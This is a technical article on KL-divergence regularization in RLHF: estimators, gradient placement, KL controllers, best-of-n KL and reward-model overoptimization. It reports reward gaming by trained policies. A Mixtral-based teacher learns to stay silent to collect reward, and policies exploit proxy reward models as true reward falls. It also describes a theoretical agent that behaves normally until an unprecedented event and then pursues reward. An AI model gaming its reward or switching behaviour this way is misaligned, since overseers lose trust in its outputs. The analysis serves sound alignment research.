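A bounded reward removes the heavy-tail problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as with a checker that marks answers right or wrong, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average reward to √(KL/2). A KL near zero then rules out a large gain in average reward, but not a rare harmful output that the checker doesn't penalize. However, bounding a reward can also remove useful incentives. In an example from the paper, a trading agent's profits are clipped, so gains or losses beyond the limits don't change its reward.

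Another remedy is to make the reward model more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares PPO runs with and without KL regularization. The regularized policy did much better with an ordinary proxy reward, but the unregularized policy did better after the reward model was fine-tuned to be pessimistic. The protection a KL penalty adds therefore depends on the reward used with it.

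### A reference policy that only imitates

Kwa and colleagues take the reference's behaviour as an acceptable baseline. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question whether staying close to the reference is the right goal. A pretrained model imitates the people who wrote its training data, and we would like the policy to behave much like those people. A small KL to the pretrained model does not ensure this.

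One reason a low KL reading can hide these differences is that KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take some bad action, a reference model trained to imitate them gives it a small probability, and the policy copies the reference model exactly. The KL from the policy to the reference model is zero, and the KL from people to the reference model is tiny. But the KL from the policy to people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes the bad action. Pretraining minimizes the KL from people to the model, which does not bound the KL from the model to people.

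Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which mixes predictions from every computable model of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Each of these models has an altered version that behaves normally until some unprecedented event, then pursues reward. Before that event, the two versions make the same predictions, so no amount of training data can make the altered one less probable relative to the original. The imitator must therefore keep giving the switch some probability.

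If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the altered models keep at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the weight, so a policy that makes the switch has a KL to the imitator of at most 0.69 · Δ nats after the event, however long it continues. Δ is small when the reward function and the event are simple to describe. Training data helps only when simple events occur in it and so stop being unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

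How serious this is depends on the size of Δ. If the switch takes 100 bits, it uses 69 nats of KL, far more than a short chat response might use. But an agent that uses 0.01 nats per token would reach 69 nats after 6,900 tokens, so the argument is stronger for agents that act over long periods. The theorem also concerns an agent that can find near-optimal strategies and an imitator that is impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues call the uncomputable imitator the main limitation of their negative results.

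They don't conclude that another distance would be better. Under a total variation constraint, the only actions whose probability rises are those that maximize the reward, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL at least ensures that actions impossible under the reference stay impossible.

The proposed solution is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people would give it. The remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. With high probability, the KL to this reference is at least as large as the KL to the people themselves, so limiting the first also limits the second. No one can compute this reference exactly either, and there was no practical approximation to test.

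### Drift that an average conceals

Cohen and colleagues' experiment with a real model also shows how averaging over positions can mislead. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral-8x7B's base model wrote those replies and also served as the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, so they built a policy whose total KL could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

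With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so the teacher could safely collect reward if both stayed silent. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, preferred the base model's teacher in 89% of comparisons. With 10 nats, the teacher only partly learned to stay silent, but the judge still preferred the base model's teacher in 85% of comparisons.

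The policy used much of its KL budget on the first few empty replies. After several silent turns, the base model also predicts silence, so staying silent adds very little KL. A budget of 20 nats over a 256-token episode averages at most 0.08 nats per token. A brief, large departure from the base model changed the rest of the episode, but the average makes it look like mild drift throughout.

Longer episodes made the per-token figure even less informative. With the same total KL budget, the average per token was lower than in shorter episodes, yet empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus on total KL. They acknowledge that their experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its being optimal. The experiment is still good evidence that a policy can steer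 a reference into a pattern that the reference then continues by itself.

Averaging over prompts hides drift in the same way. If 2% of the prompts have a KL of 4 nats and the rest have 0.02, the mean is 0.10 nats. A policy that moved by 0.10 nats on every prompt would give the same reading.

### Readings to log beside the mean

The three examples of rare outputs leave different traces:

| Change from reference to policy | KL | Forward KL | Largest log-ratio in 1,000 policy samples |
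|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer vanishes: 10% to one in a million | 0.105 | 1.06 | 0.105 |
| New answer appears: 10⁻³⁰ to 0.1% | 0.061 | 0.001 | 62, in 63% of batches |
| Harmful output spreads: one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 | 9.2, in nearly every batch |

Forward KL, estimated on responses from the reference, is the best of these readings for detecting the vanished answer. About 100 of every 1,000 reference responses give that kind of answer, and each has a log-probability 11.5 nats lower under the policy. With 1,000 responses, the estimate has a standard error of only 0.11, and the true value is 1.06. The reference doesn't change, so a program can generate these responses once and score them again at each checkpoint. Forward KL cannot replace reverse KL, because outputs that the reference hardly ever produces have almost no effect on it, as the other two rows show.

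For those outputs, the upper end of the log-ratio distribution is more useful. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten of the harmful responses, each with a log-ratio of 9.2, while all the others are near −0.01. The mean of 0.08 does not reveal this split, but the 99.5th percentile shows it. Sorting responses by log-ratio also puts these ten first for someone to read.

The 99th percentile cannot show an answer that appears once in a thousand responses, but the maximum can if the batch contains that answer. Maxima tend to rise with batch size and response length, so they should be compared across batches that match in both. It also helps to keep the largest value over several steps. A single extreme token can be an artefact of numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, so their log-probabilities should be compared before interpreting it.

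Detecting drift on particular prompts requires a separate KL estimate for each group, such as medical questions or requests in one language. In the 2% example, a batch of 512 prompts includes about ten from the affected group. By the earlier formula for the noise in k1, one response to each gives an estimate of 4 nats with a standard error of about 0.9, which is enough to distinguish it from 0.02. Smaller groups require pooling results from several batches. Generating more responses to the same few prompts is a poor substitute for adding prompts. Tang and colleagues point out that even a perfect estimate for each sampled prompt leaves the error from sampling too few prompts.

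Grouping KL by token position works the same way. In the Mixtral experiment, a chart of the KL in each block of 50 tokens would have shown the KL that silence added early on.

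## How the estimator changes the penalty's gradient

A KL estimate can be accurate on every batch and still make a poor penalty, because the optimizer uses the penalty's gradient rather than its value. The gradient lists how fast the penalty changes as each model parameter changes. It can be wrong on average even when the estimator's value is right on average.

The two common KL penalties use different estimators and apply them in different places. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) traces k1 to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 RLHF model, and k3 to DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. InstructGPT's PPO training subtracts k1 from the reward, while GRPO adds k3 to the loss. Practitioners usually choose k3 for its low variance and nonnegative values (*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026), but neither property carries over to its gradient.

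### The two parts of the gradient

Write k(y) for an unbiased estimator such as k1 or k3. The KL is the sum of π(y) · k(y) over all responses, and the policy appears in both factors. It sets the probability of drawing y, and it also appears inside the formula for k. The product rule therefore gives two terms. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, both are averages over the policy's samples:

∇KL = average of ∇k(y) + average of k(y) · ∇log π(y).

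The first term describes how the estimate for a fixed response changes with the parameters, and the second describes how the parameters change which responses the policy generates.

Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to the operations that produced the loss. The sampled tokens are fixed during this step, so putting the penalty in the loss yields only the first term. If the penalty is in the reward, the program treats the reward as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π(y), which yields only the second term. As Tang and Munos point out, neither placement gives the right gradient in general. Each is correct only if the term it omits averages to zero.

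### Gradients at a single token

Most cases follow from the fact that ∇log π, like any constant multiple of it, averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This holds because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1.

When k1 is in the loss, its gradient doesn't depend on the reference policy. Since k1 = log π − log ref and ref doesn't depend on the parameters, ∇k1 is ∇log π, which averages zero over samples from π. The penalty therefore adds noise to training but has no average effect. When k1 is in the reward, the gradient is correct, because the only term left out is ∇k1, which averages zero.

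k2 is half the square of the log-ratio, and its derivative is the log-ratio times ∇log π. In the loss, it therefore gives exactly the gradient of k1 in the reward, even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL. The term that automatic differentiation leaves out would be needed for the gradient of k2's own average, which is a different quantity from the KL.

With k3 in the loss, the derivative is (1 − r) · ∇log π. The first term, ∇log π, averages to zero under the policy. In the second term, −r · ∇log π, the factor r converts the average over the policy into an average over the reference, so the expected derivative is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(ref‖π). Shah and colleagues show that with k3 in the reward, the expected gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus this forward-KL gradient.

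*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) expresses the gradient in each of these cases as a coefficient times ∇log π. The table also gives the average gradient with respect to the logits for the running example, where π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Minimizing the penalty lowers the logits with positive entries and raises those with negative ones.

| Penalty | Coefficient | Average gradient | A, B, C |
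|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −log r | Reverse KL | 0.176, −0.098, −0.078 |
| k2 in the loss | −log r | Reverse KL | 0.176, −0.098, −0.078 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | Forward KL | 0.200, −0.100, −0.100 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | Zero | 0, 0, 0 |
| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − log r | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.024, 0.002, 0.022 |

The policy produces A too often and C too rarely compared with the reference. The first three penalties correct both, but k3 in the reward raises A and lowers C. This happens because k3 is large when a token is much rarer under the policy than under the reference, and a penalty in the reward discourages the token it falls on. The effect gets stronger as C becomes rarer. If training has already cut C's probability to 0.001, with B at 0.299, the entry for C grows from 0.022 to 0.19.

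Tang and Munos show that when k3 is used in the loss, the penalty's entire average gradient comes from k3's control variate, λ(r − 1) with λ = 1, because k1 has no average gradient there. This gradient is proportional to λ, so tuning λ to reduce the variance would also change the strength of the penalty. For two Gaussians 2 nats apart, the best λ for estimating the KL value is 0.07, and using it in the loss would reduce the average gradient to 7% of its size at λ = 1.

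### Rare and new tokens

Near r = 1, the coefficients −log r and 1 − r are almost equal, and Liu and colleagues describe k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty. K3 in the loss also gives the exact gradient of the forward KL. These two descriptions are consistent because forward and reverse KL agree to leading order when the distributions are close.

The coefficients differ widely when r is far from 1. When the policy has cut the probability of token C to 0.001, r is 200. The correct coefficient is −5.3 and that of k3 is −199. On average, k3 pushes the probability of C back up about 36 times as hard, but the push comes from one large gradient contribution about once per thousand samples. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of this coefficient is the χ² divergence from the policy to the reference, which can be very large. Many programs also cap the size of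 each gradient step, which would remove much of that contribution.

Using k3 in the loss penalizes tokens that are new to the policy's output less than the correct gradient does, because k3's coefficient can't exceed 1, however improbable the token is under the reference. If a single token decides the earlier harmful output, whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, the correct coefficient is 9.2. On average, the correct gradient then pushes against that output about nine times as strongly as k3 does.

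### A different optimum

If training only minimized the penalty, the direction of the KL would hardly matter, since both directions are zero only at π = ref. With a reward the endpoint changes. Under the forward KL, the best policy makes reward(y) + β · ref(y)/π(y) the same for every response. Calling that common value c and solving for the policy gives

π(y) = β · ref(y) / (c − reward(y)),

where c exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The usual optimum multiplies the reference by an exponential function of the reward. Here the multiplier is a simple fraction, and it behaves differently at both ends.

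The table gives the probability of a response with reward 1 when all others earn 0.

| Probability under the reference | β | Reverse-KL optimum | Forward-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The two optima agree when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, the forward KL optimum keeps almost 5% of its probability on unrewarded responses, while the reverse KL optimum keeps almost none there. In the last row, the forward KL optimum puts more than 90% of its probability on a response that the reference hardly ever produces. The forward KL therefore protects poorly against a reward model that overrates strange text, if training finds such text.

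Tang and Munos tested the theory on a problem with 100 possible responses and random rewards, drawing four samples per step. Correct gradients brought the policy closer to the usual optimum, and larger samples brought it closer still. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy got no closer, and the k3 runs converged towards the forward-KL optimum instead. Without a reward, when the policy only had to approach the reference, k3 in the loss worked, but more slowly than the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose, probably because noise in the gradient moved the parameters at random.

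### What token-level losses leave out

The analysis above considers one token at a time. Each token also affects the sequence-level KL by changing the prefixes that come later, and therefore how much the two models disagree after them. A loss that sums the token-level terms leaves out this effect, even if each term has the correct gradient.

In the earlier two-token example, the KL at the second position is 0 after A, 0.1 nats after B and 1 nat after C. The table gives the gradient with respect to the logits at the first position.

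| Part of the gradient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL at the first position | 0.176 | −0.098 | −0.078 |
| Effect on the second position | −0.084 | −0.004 | 0.088 |
| Total | 0.092 | −0.102 | 0.010 |

A token-level loss raises the probability of C, because the policy chooses C less often than the reference does. The full gradient lowers that probability slightly, because the policy departs so far from the reference after C that choosing C less often reduces the total penalty.

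The correct sequence-level gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. Earlier log-ratios can be left out because the token can't affect them, so their contribution averages to zero. k1 in the reward gives this gradient if the algorithm credits each token with its own penalty and all later ones, without discounting. k2 as a loss gives it when applied to the log-ratio of the whole response, but not when applied token by token. Liu and colleagues call k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss interchangeable, but their proof treats the whole response as a single action.

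The problem is worse for k3, because a token-level k3 loss sums forward KLs along the policy's responses instead of the reference's. Tang and Munos conclude that this loss does not give even part of the gradient of any established sequence-level divergence. The formula for the forward-KL optimum is therefore exact for a single choice but only a rough guide for long responses.

### Language-model experiments at small and large KL

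Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward for matching the known answer. They plotted reward against sequence-level KL so that runs could be compared at equal drift. Runs with k1 in the loss had the highest KL at a given reward, for every β. With β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves. Tang and Munos suggest that the KL was too small for its direction to matter, and they expect differences in long runs that move much further from the reference policy.

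In their other experiment, the model started far from the reference. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference by minimizing the KL on the smaller model's own responses. The correct token-level gradient reduced the sequence-level KL steadily, while using k3 in the loss reduced it little. The full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster than any token-level loss, and lowering that gradient's variance made the reduction faster still. The experiment has no reward, so it tests how well each penalty closes a large gap from the reference, not how well the trained model performs a task.

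Liu and colleagues compared the losses on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 7,300 math prompts, eight responses per prompt, and a high β of 0.5. Every update used fresh responses, so stale samples could not explain the results. With k1 in the loss, the curves were almost the same as in a run without a penalty. Both k2 and k3 in the loss kept the reward lower, which shows that they constrained the policy. The log-probabilities stayed closer to the reference's with k2 than with k3, and the rewards and response lengths varied less.

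### The four placements compared

*A Comedy of Estimators*, by Shah and colleagues, has the broadest comparison. They first measured the gradients on a tiny model of binary sequences whose true gradient they could compute. The gradient had little bias with k1 in the reward and the most bias with k3 in the reward. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

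The language models largely followed this pattern. k1 in the loss made training unstable at several settings, more often for Llama than for Qwen. A penalty whose gradient averages to zero should match a run with no penalty, so Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to the extra noise. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. They attribute this to high bias and variance, but the single-token example suggests a more specific cause, since this penalty can further lower the probability of rare tokens. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable.

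They then compared the two stable methods at β = 0.05 on two sets of math problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which they count as outside the training domain. The table gives the average relative improvement from using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss.

| Model | Math | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

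The correct gradient has a consistent advantage, but the size of that advantage varies in opposite directions for the two models, so these results don't support a general claim that the correct gradient helps most outside the training domain.

The comparison also used the same β for both methods, which need not mean the same strength of penalty. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum gave almost 5% of its probability to wrong answers and the reverse-KL optimum almost none. Shah and colleagues also found that a higher β consistently hurt performance, and on a code-reasoning task the run without a penalty did best. Some of the accuracy gap may therefore arise because k3 in the loss constrained the policy more tightly at that β. They found lower forward KL with k3 in the loss and lower entropy with k1 in the reward, but say neither explains the difference in accuracy. Tang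 and Munos compared methods at equal KL and saw little difference, though with a much smaller β.

A separate test supports the theory more directly. Adding an estimator to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so even k3 gives the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way for 150 steps with β = 0.1. Using k3 in both places beat using it in the loss alone and did best on the science questions, while k1 in the reward did best on math. The choice of estimator can't easily explain the improvement over k3 in the loss alone, since only the placement changed, but adding a second penalty term could also have changed the penalty's overall strength.

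### Reused and stale responses

The identities above hold only for responses sampled from the current policy. If the responses come from an older copy, ∇log π no longer averages to zero, and the average gradient of k1 in the loss becomes −∇KL(old‖π). Minimizing the penalty therefore pushes the policy away from the older copy. Each step lowers the log-probabilities of the sampled responses, which lowers k1 on them, and k1 can keep falling below zero.

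This may be what happened in an experiment in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025), which compared k1, k2 and k3 in the loss on Sudoku puzzles. A diffusion language model fills in masked tokens over several steps, in no fixed order, so it has no simple next-token probabilities. The experiment instead used a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole response. With k1, the KL estimate fell far below zero, the gradients grew, and the reward rose at first and then collapsed to zero. The paper attributes this to k1's zero average gradient, which would let the policy drift. But drift alone does not make a correctly sampled KL negative. The paper's settings list eight policy updates, which apparently means eight passes over each batch. That reuse would drive k1 down directly.

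In the same test, k3 produced extreme spikes and the reward stayed low, while k2 was smooth and reached the highest reward. The k3 result is weak evidence about GRPO on ordinary language models, because Ou and colleagues applied k3 to whole responses, which makes it far noisier than applying it to each token, as GRPO does.

Importance weights can correct the gradient as well as the value. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows which weights give each form of KL its exact gradient on samples from another policy. For the token-level reverse KL, the k1 or k3 loss is multiplied by w = π/old, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older copy.

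*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, adopts this correction for k3. It works because the samples now come from a fixed distribution, and the current policy's part in the sampling has moved into w. Automatic differentiation then finds both terms. The derivative of w is w · ∇log π, so the gradient of w · k3 is

w · (r − 1 − log r) · ∇log π + w · (1 − r) · ∇log π = −w · log r · ∇log π.

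The terms in r cancel for every sample, not just on average, which removes the coefficient that could reach −199. The correction also works for fresh responses, where w equals 1 but its derivative is not zero. A program must therefore differentiate through w. If it treats w as a constant, only the second term remains and the penalty acts as a forward KL again.

DeepSeek's stated concern was tokens that have become far less probable under the policy than under the reference. Plain k3 can give such tokens arbitrarily large weights, and DeepSeek says the resulting noise builds up and degrades later samples. DeepSeek credits the correction with more stable training but introduced several other stabilizing changes at the same time, so the correction's separate effect is unknown. Because w is a token-level weight, it also leaves the batch's prefixes uncorrected and ignores a token's effect on later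 positions.

Even uncorrected penalties can help with stale data. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on an arithmetic puzzle at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which set how many updates the sampler may lag behind the trainer. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward again scored higher on the MATH model's evaluations. None of the four penalties has a correct sequence-level gradient in this setting, so a penalty can be useful even when its gradient does not exactly match the objective's.

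### The case for k3 in the loss

The main argument for using k3 in the loss is practical, since it was stable in every setting Shah and colleagues tried and needs no credit assignment across tokens. When the KL is small, its gradient also behaves much like the correct one.

A developer may also prefer the forward KL because it protects answers that the reference already gives, and so resists the loss of variety that often accompanies reinforcement learning. Because its coefficient is bounded, it only weakly resists new reasoning steps, which is useful when a checker can confirm the answer. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) treats RLHF with a forward-KL penalty as a separate objective with its own optimal policy. Zhang and Ba also got good results in their search experiments from an explicit forward KL over the most probable tokens.

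Tang and Munos reject this defence and consider the forward-KL effect a bug. They note that Zhang and colleagues found it independently and discussed it as part of penalty design. The objection is fair for code described as minimizing the reverse KL. It is weaker against a developer who wants a forward KL, though such a developer has better ways to get it. k3 can restore a vanishing token only when the policy samples it, while a sum over the tokens that are likely under the reference would include it every time the policy reaches the prefix before it. Responses sampled from the reference would also cover prefixes that the policy no longer reaches.

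The correct reverse-KL gradient seems the better default for a learned reward model, because reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar text and the forward KL penalty is weakest there.

### What this does to the curve

With k1 in the loss, a program can log an accurate KL on fresh samples while the penalty adds only noise to the gradient, even though the loss includes β times that KL. The KL curve then doesn't respond consistently to β. In a working setup, a larger β should give a lower KL after the same number of steps, apart from differences between random seeds. If raising β twentyfold leaves the curve where it was, the penalty's gradient may be only noise, or the penalty may be too small relative to the reward to lower the KL at either setting.

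One batch is enough to distinguish k1 in the loss from the other penalties in the table. The test is to compute the gradient of the penalty alone, then compute it again on the same responses with a different model as the reference. With k1 in the loss, the two gradients are identical because the gradient doesn't depend on the reference. With any other penalty, they should differ.

That check doesn't catch the problem with using k3 in the reward, where the gradient depends on the reference but can push the policy away from it. A short run with the task reward switched off catches it. The run should start from a policy that has already drifted from the reference, and the KL should fall if the penalty is working. Running several seeds helps, since noise alone can move the KL either way.

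The logged KL can rise even when the penalty is working, because the penalty may limit a different KL. In the example of the one-in-a-million response with β = 0.1, the reverse-KL optimum has a reverse KL of 0.19 nats. The forward-KL optimum, which k3 in the loss leads to, has a reverse KL of 12.1 nats and a forward KL of only 2.3. A run with k3 in the loss could settle there with its penalty working as its gradient dictates, and a chart of the reverse KL would look as if there were no penalty.

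## KL curves in RLHF with a learned reward model

In RLHF, researchers plot KL against training step to show how quickly the policy moves away from the reference. They also plot average reward against KL, with one point per checkpoint and no time axis. This curve starts at zero KL, with the reference's own average reward.

Plotting reward against KL makes runs comparable because the number of steps needed to reach a given KL depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. If one run reaches a reward of 2 at 10 nats after 500 steps and another does so after 2,000, their plots of KL against step look very different, but their plots of reward against KL share that point. A run that reaches the same reward at 5 nats has a better tradeoff between reward and KL, however many steps it took. The comparison is only fair if the runs use the same reference, prompts, sampling temperature and reward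 model, and combine per-token KL values in the same way.

Researchers also use this chart to compare finished runs with different values of β. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots runs this way, and those with a higher KL don't always have a higher reward. The paper attributes this to noise in training, so one run lying slightly above another is weak evidence that its method is better.

An accelerating curve of KL against step can be normal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that KL grew roughly with the square of the step count when PPO had no KL penalty, and levelled off with stronger penalties. Near the reference, KL is quadratic in the parameter change, so a policy that moves at a steady pace in one direction has four times the KL after twice as many steps. Plotting √KL against step turns this quadratic curve into a straight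 line, which makes changes in the policy's pace easier to see.

### A controller that aims for a target KL

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β. After each KL measurement, the controller computes

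error = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 · error.

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the value used for descriptive text, and β is 0.1. If the measured KL is 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2 and raises β to 0.1 · 1.02 = 0.102. If the next measurement is 5.4 nats, the relative error is −0.1, and β falls to 0.102 · 0.99, or about 0.101.

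The clip limits each change to 2%, so β needs at least 35 updates to double. This keeps one noisy reading from disrupting training, but it makes the controller slow. At the start of a run the KL is zero, so β falls by 2% per update until the KL gets near the target. After 50 such updates β is at 36% of its initial value, and the policy may overshoot the target before β recovers. If sampling error makes the KL reading too low, the controller weakens the penalty, which has a lasting effect.

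Under such a controller, a flat KL curve shows that the controller is holding its target, but the model may still be changing. For the earlier three-token reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the policies (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.156, 0.344) both have a KL of 0.085 nats to the reference. The first policy raises the probability of token A, while the second raises that of token C, and the KL from the second policy to the first is 0.22 nats. Training could move the model from one to the other while the KL curve stayed flat.

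Two other curves can reveal such a change. One is the KL to a checkpoint saved when the original curve first became flat, which measures the change directly. The other is β, which at the best tradeoff between reward and KL equals the extra reward that one more nat would bring. If β climbs from 0.1 to 0.3 while the KL stays at 6 nats, the controller has tripled the penalty to keep the KL there. The policy may have found a new way to score highly, or someone may have changed the scale of the reward.

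Reward can also fall during training with a KL controller. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run, with a controller that started at β = 0.05, in which reward began to drop partway through training. The paper attributes the drop to the KL penalty, which grew as the policy moved far from the reference until it dominated the reward. Without any KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher KL.

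According to Lambert, practice has since returned to a small fixed β, or to no penalty at all in many reasoning recipes, and a rewrite of TRL removed its adaptive controller. With a fixed β, a KL plateau usually means that the opposing pulls of the reward and the penalty roughly balance. In older RLHF runs, β may have changed during training, so readers need the β curve to interpret the KL curve.

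### Reward and the square root of KL

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported the first regularity in plots of reward against KL. Reward rose almost linearly with √KL during training, and the lines for different policies were roughly parallel when the policies were trained and evaluated with the same reward models.

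Bai and colleagues explain that if the policy moves a small distance t in some direction, the average reward changes in proportion to t and the KL in proportion to t², so the reward changes in proportion to √KL. They inferred that most of RLHF training stays in the range where this approximation holds.

But a straight line doesn't establish that. The earlier limit for normally distributed utility applies to any normally distributed reward, so a given KL can raise the average reward by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations. The optimal policies reach this limit at every KL, so a policy near the best tradeoff would follow a straight line even after large changes. The formula also supports another of their guesses, that the linear relation is an upper limit on the reward available at each KL, at least when rewards are normally distributed.

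Both explanations concern the reward that training maximizes, and neither implies that the responses get better at the same rate.

### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling raises reward without training. It draws n responses from the reference, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This procedure is itself a policy, and many papers place it on the same KL axis as RL with the formula

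KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation replaces each response with its reward rank u, the fraction of the reference's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie and each has a tiny probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference. The highest of n ranks is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The reference's density is 1, so the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u. Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 64, this is 4.159 − 0.984 = 3.17 nats.

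Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that this expression is only an upper bound in general. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs with different rewards. Even if best-of-n always chose the higher-reward output, that output's probability would only double, so the true KL never exceeds log 2 = 0.69 nats. At n = 64 the expression gives more than four times that, and the gap grows with n.

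The formula is accurate when the n samples rarely contain the same response twice. If no response has probability above δ under the reference policy, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 0.008 nats. Long free-form responses usually meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't. For cases where repeats are common, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the selected response's probability under the reference policy and is never larger than the formula's value.

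### Where gold reward peaks

A learned reward is a proxy for human judgment, so a rising reward curve doesn't establish that people would prefer the responses. Measuring human preference at many points on a KL curve requires many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers.

This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO without a KL penalty or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the initial policy's average score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1.

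With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

RL: d · (a − b · log d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) The term a · d is linear in √KL, and the term with b bends the curve down. Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak. Under the RL formula, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

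The table shows the RL formula with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.4. The proxy column is √KL, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly linearly with it.

| KL in nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |

Gold reward peaks at 20 nats, and by 100 nats it has lost more than half of its gain. The proxy reward keeps rising, and the KL would too. Neither curve has a bend or other mark at the point where gold reward starts to fall.

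Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula also extrapolated well, but this is weaker evidence because they had already seen the later data when they chose it. The RL formula can't be right near the reference policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller b, so gold reward kept rising to a higher KL. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

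Noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, gold reward rises half as much as proxy reward and never falls, however far optimization goes. Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but the policy might then write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

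### What the KL penalty did to gold reward

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several penalty strengths and a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy reward model. At a given KL, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but about the same gold reward. The penalty made the KL and the gold reward level off earlier, so its effect on gold reward was like stopping an unpenalized run early.

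The penalty therefore raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which practitioners normally see, without raising the true reward they care about. If two methods differ only in proxy reward at equal KL, the one with the higher proxy reward may just be exploiting the reward model more.

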